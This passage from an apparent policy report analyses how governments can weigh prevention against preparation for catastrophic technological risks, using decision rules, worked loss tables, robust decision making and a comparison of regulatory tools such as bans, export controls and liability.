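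The adjustment of capital can go either way. Saving more makes sense if wealth will be worth more to people just after the event than just before it. A simple formula gives the extra return on saving:

extra return = hazard rate × (value of a unit of wealth after the event / its value before − 1).

If the hazard rate is 2% a year and wealth is worth one and a half times as much after the event, the extra return is one percentage point a year. Wealth is worth more afterwards when the event makes people poorer at once, so that they badly need their savings.

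But if the catastrophe takes long enough to have its full effect, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found that the best response is to save less. Just after the tipping point, incomes are still high, but people know their capital will earn less in the coming decades, so they have a reason to spend more and invest less. An extra unit of wealth may then be worth only 0.9 times as much as before, which makes the extra return −0.2 percentage points a year.

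The case for the carbon price remains, because a slow catastrophe still causes losses. The result also does not mean that purpose-built defences can wait. A sea wall that takes twenty years to build may have to be started early even if the sea rises slowly.

### Several barriers in a row

Tsur and Zemel's planner sometimes puts all effort into prevention, but *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) usually recommends spreading it across three successive barriers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. "Resilience" in this sense is narrower than the general capacity to withstand shocks. Response and resilience are both forms of adaptation, and shelters and food stores count as preparation.

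The chance of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 0.006, or six in a thousand. Halving any one of them halves the total to 0.003. A planner should therefore ask which failure chance would be cheapest to halve, and not where the same money buys the most percentage points. Cutting the chance of failed prevention by five points, from 0.1 to 0.05, does more good than cutting the chance of failed resilience by ten points, from 0.3 to 0.2.

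When a defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure may be very hard. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, however well people respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

The case for spreading effort comes from diminishing returns. Suppose that halving a barrier's chance of failure costs $1 billion the first time and $2 billion the second. A government with $3 billion can halve one barrier's chance twice, cutting the overall risk to a quarter, or halve all three once, cutting it to an eighth. A government with only $1 billion has to choose one barrier, so the advice to spread effort applies to governments with large budgets.

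Full prevention with no preparation is optimal in Tsur and Zemel's model because the planner can bring the hazard to exactly zero by giving up the activity. If c is zero, so is the total, and the other barriers don't matter. Nobody can eliminate the hazard from asteroids, and a government can rarely be sure it has eliminated the hazard from a microbe that a hidden laboratory could make. The later barriers still matter when some chance of failure will always remain.

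The layered account, however, omits the effect of preparation on behaviour. If a government halves e to 0.15, and laboratories respond by taking enough extra risk to raise c to 0.2, the total returns to 0.006. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered interactions between the layers, and give the example of a travel restriction that slows a pandemic but also slows research on a treatment.

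Barriers can also fail together. The rate g is how often response fails when prevention has already failed, and it may be much higher than the rate in ordinary times. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major war in which all three barriers would certainly fail, and that their overall failure rates, including the war, are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.006 chance that all three fail. But the war alone contributes 0.05, and the peacetime failure rates, which are about 0.05, 0.16 and 0.26, add another 0.002. The true chance is about 0.052, nearly nine times the figure from multiplying the overall rates.

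This changes where money should go, because halving the peacetime failure rate of any one barrier lowers the total by only about 0.001, whereas halving the chance of war brings it down to about 0.027. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions like war risk factors, and recommend working on them even when they could not cause extinction themselves. They cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept the airport from using its usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. They also advise against keeping the plans for a power cut on a computer.

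### The value of waiting

So far the planner has known the odds from the start and learned nothing new. A planner who expects to learn more can also delay. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined a wilderness that could be developed but not restored. They showed that the chance to learn what the wilderness is worth is an extra reason to preserve it for now, even for a planner who cares only about expected values.

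Suppose that a government can approve a new technology now or in ten years, and can never withdraw it. The technology brings a benefit of 10 during the first ten years. After that it turns out to be harmless with a probability of 80%, and brings a further 40, or harmful with a probability of 20%, and costs 100. Approving it now has an expected value of

10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 22.

That is well above zero, so the technology would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose research will show within the ten years whether the technology is harmful. A government that waits can then approve it if it is harmless and reject it if it is harmful, for an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 20 and gives up a benefit of 10, so it is worth 10 more than approving at once. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value.

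The gain from waiting depends on two assumptions. If the government learns nothing from the research, waiting is worth only 12, because the government faces the same gamble later without the first ten years of benefit. If the government can withdraw a harmful technology before it does damage, approving now is worth 42, and delay is a waste. A pause is therefore easier to defend when it comes with a research programme and when the technology would be hard to recall.

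Delay also forgoes benefits. If the first ten years were worth 25 instead of 10, as they might be for a medical treatment, approving now would be worth 37 and waiting still only 32. Some losses from delay are also irreversible, since patients who die during a pause cannot benefit from a later approval. The opportunity may also disappear, for instance if a species dies out before a new method that could have saved it is approved. If the first ten years are worth 10 but there is a one-in-three chance that the opportunity will be gone by the end of them, waiting is worth about 21, slightly less than approving now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes a similar point about the climate, where it may be impossible to recover the money spent on early action or to reverse the warming caused by delay.

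The value of learning may also matter less than other uncertainties in the calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of learning justified more conservation, but mattered much less than conventional questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Adopting a technology gradually

A government need not choose between approving a technology everywhere and holding it back everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt when its yearly gain exceeds

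μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ the hazard rate if it will, η the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L the present value of the loss if it can't.

In their example μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half, so the yearly chance that a disaster happens and a sector is then stuck starts at 0.5%. As with the laboratories holding the microbe, μ falls as years pass without a disaster, to about 8% after twenty years and about 3% after forty. Sectors should adopt the technology in order of how much harm it could do in them, starting with the least. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

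Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. More capable technology does more damage if people misuse it, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses relatively little. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4% in their example. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. With 3.8% growth, the present value is 500. Much of the extra caution therefore comes from a growth rate just below the discount rate. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, they find that faster growth speeds up the best adoption path instead.

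Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether it uses the technology in every sector or in none. If people can discover harmful uses only by using the technology, they learn nothing by holding it back everywhere, and it would be better to start in a few sectors where mistakes would do little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying such experiments. They add that if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the best policy. Investing in defences would then bring the benefits sooner.

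Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a huge amount of uncertainty about the values of their parameters, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts or targets. For instance, they set the 20% starting belief by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms.

### What breaks when the models are applied to technology

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows the hazard function of a new technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a set of forecasts of extreme risks from AI whose 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. In the table above, a difference that large separates almost no restraint from complete prevention. A planner who thought 0.0001 and 0.01 equally likely could use their average, about 0.005, and would end up with a mixed policy that neither group of forecasters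 would choose. The answer would depend on the weights, but by the same formulas full prevention could be best only if the higher figure had a weight of at least about 80%. Governments that do not trust any such average need decision rules that work without probabilities.

A planner in Tsur and Zemel's example would soon learn from experience that an estimate was wrong, because events come every couple of years. A technology transition may happen only once, so planners may not discover the error until it is too late to act on it. Companies and scientists could help improve the estimate, but Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, which gives them little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Tsur and Zemel derived their formulas only for events that strike at random, and they note that a hidden threshold requires a different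 analysis and leads to different policies.

The models also assume a single planner, while most technologies have competing developers. In Tsur and Zemel's example, a producer who bore only a tenth of the damage would count the cost of an extra unit as 0.125 instead of 1.25. Without preparation, the stock of gas would then settle at 187.5 instead of 75. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt a dangerous technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. A cautious developer also gains little by waiting if a rival will release the same technology anyway. In the two-period example, the developer would give up the first ten years of benefit, and the world would still face a 20% chance of harm.

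A country that has no influence over the hazard can still prepare. Tsur and Withagen (2011), in *Preparing for catastrophic climate change*, worked out when this is worthwhile for a country facing an event that would permanently reduce its income. Suppose the economy is not growing, the hazard rate is 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%, defences wear out at 3% a year, and the country has a moderate dislike of inequality between generations (an elasticity of 2 in their formula). If the country would lose 20% of its income when unprepared, the first dollar of preparation pays only if it would save at least 7.7 cents a year after the event. If it would lose 60%, 1.9 cents a year is enough, because each dollar matters more to poorer people. They found that a growing economy should always prepare eventually, because it can afford more and has more to lose.

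De Zeeuw and Zemel discuss models of "doomsday" events, which destroy everything of value. In these models, the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 3% and a 2% yearly chance of doomsday, the planner discounts the future at 5%, and a benefit fifty years away is worth about 8% of its face value instead of 22%. If nobody can change the hazard, the best policy is to pollute more than if there were no hazard, since there is less of a future to protect. If pollution raises the hazard, the planner also has a reason to pollute less, and the best policy may be to pollute either more or less.

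Few people would accept that as advice about human extinction. It follows from counting only people's discounted welfare before extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that, on many moral views, extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone because it would also rule out all future generations. Valuing that loss more highly strengthens the case for prevention very quickly. Under Tsur and Zemel's formula without preparation, even the first unit of emissions is not worthwhile once the hazard sensitivity times the damage reaches 0.08. At the lowest sensitivity in the table, that takes a damage of 800 instead of 10. The formula assumes that events can recur, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a valuation that no experiment can check may determine the whole policy.

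The effect on preparation depends on whether preparing would save anything. In Tsur and Withagen's model, the case for preparing grows without limit as the unprepared loss approaches the whole of income, because even a small amount of remaining income is then extremely valuable. If no defence would change the outcome, ψ′(k) is zero and so is the best k. For the lethal microbe, a government would need to find out whether sealed shelters and stored food would keep some people alive. If they would, a modest supply could be worth a great deal, even to a government that spends nearly everything else on prevention.

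## Choosing when the odds cannot be estimated

A government that does not trust any estimate of the odds may still have a rough idea of what each policy would cost in each kind of future. Decision theorists put this knowledge in a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each kind of future. In the invented example below, a new technology may bring no transition, a transition that a prepared society can absorb, or one so severe that preparation hardly helps. The losses, in billions of dollars, cover everything the government cares about, including any benefits a policy gives up.

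| Policy | No transition | Absorbable transition | Unabsorbable transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Mix of both | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| Neither | 0 | 60 | 100 |

Prevention leads to a loss of 30 in every state, because the government pays for enforcement and goes without the technology whether or not the danger was real. This assumes, for now, that prevention always works. Preparation costs 10 and reduces the total loss from an absorbable transition from 60 to 20, but in an unabsorbable one it prevents no more than 10 in damage. The mix combines a partial restriction with some preparation.

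### Three rules and three choices

A cautious government might choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, a rule known as maximin. It would then choose prevention, because the loss under prevention is never more than 30.

Another government might worry more about how its choice will look in hindsight. The regret for a policy in a given state is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for that state. If no transition comes, a government that chose prevention has lost 30 when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is 30. If an unabsorbable transition comes, a government that only prepared has lost 100 when it could have lost 30, so its regret is 70. Under the regret rule (minimax regret), the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mix, with a largest regret of 25.

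A government that trusted its odds could choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. If it put the odds of the three states at 70%, 25% and 5%, preparation would have an expected loss of 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 17, the lowest of the four policies.

| Policy | Largest loss | Largest regret | Expected loss at 70%, 25% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | **30** | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare | 100 | 70 | **17** |
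| Mix of both | 55 | **25** | 23 |
| Neither | 100 | 70 | 20 |

A government that cannot estimate the odds can still use the expected-loss rule by asking which odds would change its choice. If the chance of an absorbable transition stays at 25% and the chance of an unabsorbable one is p, the expected loss is 12.5 + 90p for preparation, 21.25 + 35p for the mix, and 30 for prevention. Preparation is therefore best while p is below about 16%, the mix is best from there to 25%, and prevention is best above that. Two experts who put p at 1% and 10% should both recommend preparation, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. A third who puts p at 20%, only double the second estimate, should recommend the mix.

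None of the rules is safe to apply mechanically. The worst-case rule ranks options only by their largest loss. If prevention cost 54 instead of 30, a government following the rule would still prefer it to the mix, even though it would save only 1 in the worst state and lose an extra 34 or 29 in the others. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models of the climate and the economy, concludes that the rule often leads to choices that are too conservative.

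Under the regret rule, the choice can depend on an option that nobody intends to take. Suppose the government decides that doing nothing is politically impossible and deletes the bottom row. The smallest possible loss without a transition rises from 0 to 10, so the largest regret for prevention falls from 30 to 20. The largest regret for the mix stays at 25, so the government switches from the mix to prevention even though it has learned nothing new about the technology.

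Giving every state the same odds is less neutral than it looks, because the preferred option then depends on how the analyst divides the states. With three states, prevention has an expected loss of 30, against 33 for the mix. But the analyst could just as well divide "no transition" into three states, in which the technology fails in the laboratory, fails in the market, or succeeds harmlessly. Each of the five states then has odds of 20%, and the mix has the lowest expected loss, at 28.

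### When prevention can fail

Bans can fail, so a government may bear the losses from prevention and still suffer the transition. If the transition is unabsorbable, the government then loses 30 + 100 = 130. Prevention now has the largest possible loss of any option, so a government that follows the worst-case rule no longer chooses it. It chooses the mix instead, provided that the partial restriction in the mix cannot also fail. If the restriction can fail, the mix might lose as much as 120, while preparation and doing nothing each have a largest possible loss of 100. The worst-case rule then gives no reason to prefer preparation over doing nothing, even though preparation would save 40 in an absorbable transition and waste only 10 if no transition came.

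If no policy can rule out a disaster, any loss incurred in trying to prevent it makes the worst case worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die whatever anyone does. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12, and the harm that the chemical does to animals drinking the water as a loss of 5. The worst case is therefore a loss of 17 if the authorities treat the lake and 12 if they don't, so under the worst-case rule they leave it alone. Under the regret rule they treat it, because their largest regret is 5 if they do and 7 if they don't. Hansson defends leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke, also discussed in the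 encyclopedia, prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to the benefits that caution gives up.

The regret rule works better when bans may fail. If we split the unabsorbable state into one where restrictions work and one where they fail, and the mix loses 120 in the second, the largest regret is still 25 for the mix, 30 for prevention and 70 for each of the other two policies. Regret is small in the second state because every policy turns out badly there.

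A small failure rate in prevention can change the choice of a government that uses odds. At p = 30%, the expected loss is 30 for prevention and 31.75 for the mix. If prevention fails in 6% of the cases where an unabsorbable transition would otherwise have come, its expected loss rises to 31.8, slightly more than the mix's. This assumes that the figure of 55 for the mix already allows for leaks.

### The precautionary principle

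Regulators seldom mention the worst-case rule. They are more likely to appeal to the precautionary principle, which people often summarise as "better safe than sorry". Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof that it caused lung disease and by then could no longer prevent much of the harm. Laid out as an argument, the strong version has four steps:

1. An activity may do serious harm to health or the environment.
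2. The evidence for this is credible but falls short of proof.
3. When both are true, the lack of proof is not a reason to put off measures that are worth their cost.
4. Whoever wants to carry on the activity must show that it is safe, and until then regulators should restrict it.

The weak version stops at step 3. Governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, for threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which covers any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. The Wingspread Statement doesn't specify what the proponent has to prove, which is important because nobody can show that a new technology carries no risk.

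In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a useful truism. At the time, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. He objects to the strong version, which "leads in no direction at all". Restrictions create risks of their own, so a rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm can forbid both an activity and its restriction. Strict testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

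Sunstein gives the example of a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that the US government was considering. Each year, it would cost over $200 million and might save more than a hundred lives, or as few as five. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells, where the water could contain even more arsenic. The precautionary principle therefore supports or opposes the stricter limit depending on whether a regulator considers only the tap water or only the wells.

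Sunstein argues that the principle appeals to people because they feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received, and because they often overlook the side effects of regulation. This plausibly explains why the principle seems to give clear advice, although a belief held for psychological reasons can still be right.

The loss table shows when his objection holds. Suppose the principle forbids any policy that might lose 50 or more. If prevention always works, it is the only policy allowed, so the principle can guide the choice. If prevention can fail, it could lose 130, and the other three policies could each lose 55 or more, so the principle forbids all four. It also forbids all four if the government failed to count patients who would die without the technology and including them raises the loss from prevention to 60.

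The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of criticism in 2006 by restricting the principle. He would apply the worst-case rule only when all of several conditions, borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls, are met. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are that nobody has reliable odds; that the minimum the rule guarantees is acceptable; that the decision-makers care little about gains above that minimum; and that the policies the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic.

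In the original table, these conditions support prevention only if the government lacks reliable odds, can live with a loss of 30, and does not much mind losing 30 when it could have lost 10 or nothing. It must also regard a loss of 55 as unacceptable, because otherwise the mix remains a permissible choice. That loss might be acceptable to a rich country but not to a poor one. If every policy can fail badly, none guarantees an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's rule does not apply and the government must decide some other way. Gardiner therefore avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, but only by giving no advice in many of the cases where regulators most want it.

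If a "realistic" outcome means one that is not too improbable, the government needs the odds that it is assumed not to know. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a related principle, would have the government ask instead whether there are scientific grounds for taking the threat seriously, such as a known mechanism or a close precedent. This test would exclude a catastrophe for which nobody can describe a mechanism, but it would admit the lethal engineered microbe, because nature has already produced microbes that spread easily and others that kill most of the people they infect.

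Other philosophers think Gardiner took the wrong approach. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several precautionary practices from navigation together fit people's intuitions better than his single rule does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) keeps the concern with bad outcomes but bases it on risk-avoidance rather than a dislike of unknown odds. A risk-avoidant government gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies, without ignoring the others. For example, a government that believed p was 5% but weighted the unabsorbable state as though its probability were 20% would choose the mix. Risk-avoidance seems to better explain why people insure their houses, since they do so even when the odds of a fire are well known.

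### Running a plan through many futures

A government facing a real technology may need to consider thousands of combinations of assumptions, rather than a table with three states and agreed losses, and experts will disagree about what a policy would do in each. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses computer models to estimate how policies would perform across these combinations. A robust strategy does acceptably well in many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Planners using this method start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it.

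A computer model can help with this kind of choice without predicting the future. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, credits Steve Bankes with distinguishing two ways of using a model. One is to combine everything known into a single model and treat it as a stand-in for the real system. The other, exploratory modelling, is to accept that many models are plausible and run a large number of them to see how the conclusions change with the assumptions.

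*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water wholesaler in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, used the method. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. In 2007 RAND helped it test the plan.

The work began with a list of the options, the uncertainties, a model connecting the two, and a measure of success. The options included recycling more water, using it more efficiently, and storing surplus water for dry years. The uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water, and whether the agency would meet its own targets for recycling and groundwater. The plan counted as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

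The results can depend heavily on that limit. If the government in the loss table counts any loss up to 30 as a success, prevention succeeds in all three states. If it sets the limit at 25, prevention succeeds in none of them, while preparation and the mix succeed in two.

The analysts then ran the water plan through 200 combinations of assumptions, up to 2030. It failed in 120. This does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had worked out how likely the combinations were.

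Next they searched the results for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan should do fairly well. This gave the managers a specific weakness to address.

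Finally, they revised the plan and ran it again. In one version, the agency would do nothing extra at first but would check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large, and act if it had. That alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to also add more recycling and more storage for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Carrying out all the extra measures at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to implement.

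Most of the improvement came from the agency's willingness to change course later, which works because water shortages develop slowly. At the recent pace reported by METR, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double more than sixteen times between one of the agency's checks and the next. A government facing a fast transition would need to check more often or put more of the measures in place at the start.

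The figures also describe the plan's performance in a model, and cannot show that the region will end up with cheaper water. But according to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis helped the agency win support for the plan, even among people who doubted climate change. Those people could agree that the plan should work in a dry climate without accepting a climate forecast.

### What AI governance has and has not tried

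Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that the method is needed more than ever. Human activity and its effects on the planet have grown rapidly for seventy-five years, and he expects some kind of transformation of society whatever governments do. He argues that experts who offer predictions during this period are bound to be surprised, and that each surprise can reduce the public's trust in them. He recommends that they use several models, expect to learn as they go, and develop robust plans with the people those plans will affect. This is a reasonable case for changing what experts offer, but it does not show that governments make better decisions when they use the method, which would require comparing them with similar governments that do not.

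Some AI strategies already aim for robustness. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

The computational method, which tests a proposed policy against thousands of possible futures to find out where it fails, seems to be almost untried in AI governance. Researchers have produced forecasts, scenarios and exercises. They have also built models of how AI competition might develop, mostly to illustrate a danger, answer a particular question or support a particular policy.

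A policy on advanced chips could depend on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive, how many chips other countries have stockpiled, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chipmaking machines. Ten such factors with three possibilities each produce 59,049 combinations. A team writing scenarios by hand might cover a dozen of them.

The California analysts could build on hydrologists' fairly good understanding of how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has equally reliable equations for how a chip shortage affects the abilities of AI models two years later, or for how those abilities lead to damage. Analysts could vary the equations as well as the inputs, but they would then learn less from each run. If several governments and research groups test their plans on the same model, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

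Language models might help to fill the gap by playing the parts of companies, officials and voters. Chen warns that people tend to describe a situation, read the simulation's answer and judge whether it sounds plausible, when they would learn more by varying the conditions systematically. Language models also tend to produce likely outputs, so a policymaker could run a thousand simulations and see much the same future in each.

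### Objections to robust planning

Critics object that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. This is true of the loss table, where the case for prevention depends entirely on the unabsorbable state. If an analyst leaves out that column, preparation has both the smallest worst-case loss, at 20, and the smallest maximum regret, at 10.

Supporters reply that analysts can search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the method with a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology. The analysts compared the policies in 1,611 simulated futures, all consistent with economic history since 1950. A carbon tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and the climate did little damage, and a tax combined with subsidies did best otherwise. A search program then spent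 weeks looking for futures that would contradict this finding, and found none. That is stronger evidence than a handful of chosen scenarios could provide, but the program could only search futures the model could represent, so it could not detect dangers that nobody had thought to include.

Another complaint is that these methods still use probabilities implicitly. An analyst who counts the futures in which a plan fails is in effect giving each future the same weight. If the California analysts had sampled more dry futures, the 2005 plan would have failed more often, even with the same climate and the same plan. The strict Bayesian from the beginning of this report would say that the analysts might as well have stated their odds openly.

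That criticism is right about the counting, but the method does not have to end with a count. The California managers learned more from the three conditions under which their plan failed than from the number 120, and a different sample would probably have pointed to much the same conditions. Once people know the conditions, they can debate how likely they are. They usually need to decide whether the odds are above or below some threshold, such as the 16% at which the government in the loss table should switch from preparation to the mix, and they can often agree on that without agreeing on an exact probability.

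Lempert and colleagues give the example of the US Congress deciding in 2007 whether to renew the federal terrorism insurance programme. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would decide to cover. The programme saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the programme. RAND had used an insurance-industry estimate of the chance of an attack, but it also showed what would follow if that estimate was wrong.

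Robust plans may also be too cautious, because a government that insists on an acceptable result in every future may reject a policy that would do much better in most of them. In the loss table, with odds of 70%, 25% and 5%, choosing the mix raises expected loss by 6 compared with preparation, but reduces the loss by 45 if the transition proves unabsorbable. Whether this is too cautious depends partly on how much the government trusts the 5% estimate.

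In climate policy, at least, robustness can favour bolder action. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 published models of the climate and the economy. They found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy chosen by the regret rule ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy chosen by giving every model equal odds. Peak warming under the regret rule's policy averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C, while across all the policies it reached as much as 5°C.

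The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. A policy chosen for its low average regret also reached zero emissions in 2050, so the result did not depend only on the worst case. The result also depended on which models were used, because the highest regrets came mainly from those in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists still disagree about whether it does.

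The regret rule can therefore lead to bold or moderate policies, depending on the losses. With the losses in the table, it narrowly leads to the mix. If the mix lost 61 in an unabsorbable transition instead of 55, its largest regret would be 31, and the government would choose prevention.

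## Matching policy tools to the features of a risk

Once a government has decided roughly how much to prevent and how much to prepare, it must choose specific measures. Two technologies may require the same amount of prevention but different tools if one depends on a rare machine that a regulator can track and the other on a file that anyone can copy.

### What each tool acts on

Bans and moratoria both stop an activity altogether, but a ban has no end date, while a moratorium lasts until a set date or until researchers have answered some question. Licensing allows the activity but restricts who may carry it out and how, as with nuclear power stations. Export controls keep equipment, materials or know-how from leaving a country. Input screening means that a supplier checks the order and the customer at the point of sale. Some companies that make DNA to order do this to catch requests for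 parts of dangerous viruses.

Staged release slows the spread of a technology without stopping it. The developer gives the technology to a few users, watches what goes wrong, and then widens access. This resembles the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. However, a three-month trial won't reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Liability makes whoever causes damage pay for it, so companies have a reason to be careful even where the regulator doesn't know which precautions work. Insurers can add to the pressure by refusing to cover careless customers. Both tools weaken when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore lose money on average by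 spending $50 million to remove the risk entirely. A law could require it to buy insurance for the full amount, if any insurer could bear such a loss.

Monitoring does not reduce a risk by itself, but most other tools depend on it. Inspectors need it to find people who break a ban, and hospitals need it to learn that an outbreak has begun. Hardening makes the targets of an attack or accident more difficult to damage, for instance by repairing software or improving ventilation in public buildings. Stockpiles and recovery plans limit harm once something has gone wrong.

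Marchant and Stevens, in *Resilience*, recommend more use of such measures for emerging technologies. Risk analysis and precaution both require regulators to predict realistic risks in advance, which they have struggled to do. Resilience also requires some prediction, since stockpiled masks are useful only if the next disease spreads through the air. Spare hospital beds and food reserves help in many more kinds of emergency.

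### Seven questions for choosing among them

| Question | Answer and favoured tools | Contrary answer and favoured tools |
|---|---|---|
| Could society survive the event? | No: bans, strict licensing | Yes: liability and insurance, stockpiles, recovery plans |
| Is there a chokepoint? | Yes: export controls, screening of inputs | No: hardening of targets, monitoring for the first signs of harm |
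| How many actors must comply? | A few: an agreed moratorium, licensing | Many: hardening and stockpiles, or a ban backed by penalties |
| Can violations be seen? | Yes: bans with inspections | No: controls on inputs that can be seen, hardening |
| How long does preparation take? | Longer than the likely warning: hardening and stockpiles now, with a moratorium or staged release to gain time | Less than the likely warning: a recovery plan and standby contracts |
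| Can the step be undone? | No: a moratorium during research, trials in containment | Yes: staged release with monitoring, liability |
| Will the regulated react by evasion? | Probably: licensing on terms most will accept, monitoring, measures for coping | Probably not: bans, strict licensing |

Survival comes first because liability, stockpiles and recovery plans all assume that courts, hospitals and governments will still be working after a disaster. If those institutions might not be working, these tools are at best a backup.

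A chokepoint is a scarce input or step that every user of a technology needs and a regulator can control. The regulator can then watch a handful of suppliers instead of thousands of users. Advanced chips are the best-known example, and much of the dispute over AI nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities) is about how long such controls can remain effective. Controls also give those they target a reason to smuggle the input or learn to make it themselves. Once somebody has put a program on the internet, users can get it without going through a supplier, and the remaining option is to protect whatever it could damage.

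The number of actors matters because small chances of failure add up. If each actor has a 1% chance of breaking a ban in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. The harm from a violation depends on whose effort determines the outcome. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, summarises a classification by the economist Scott Barrett. One country or coalition could deflect an asteroid, and would probably find it worthwhile to act alone. Curbing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, so a few defectors do limited damage. Nuclear nonproliferation depends on restraint by each country that might want a weapon. A ban on making the lethal microbe would also depend on restraint, and a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

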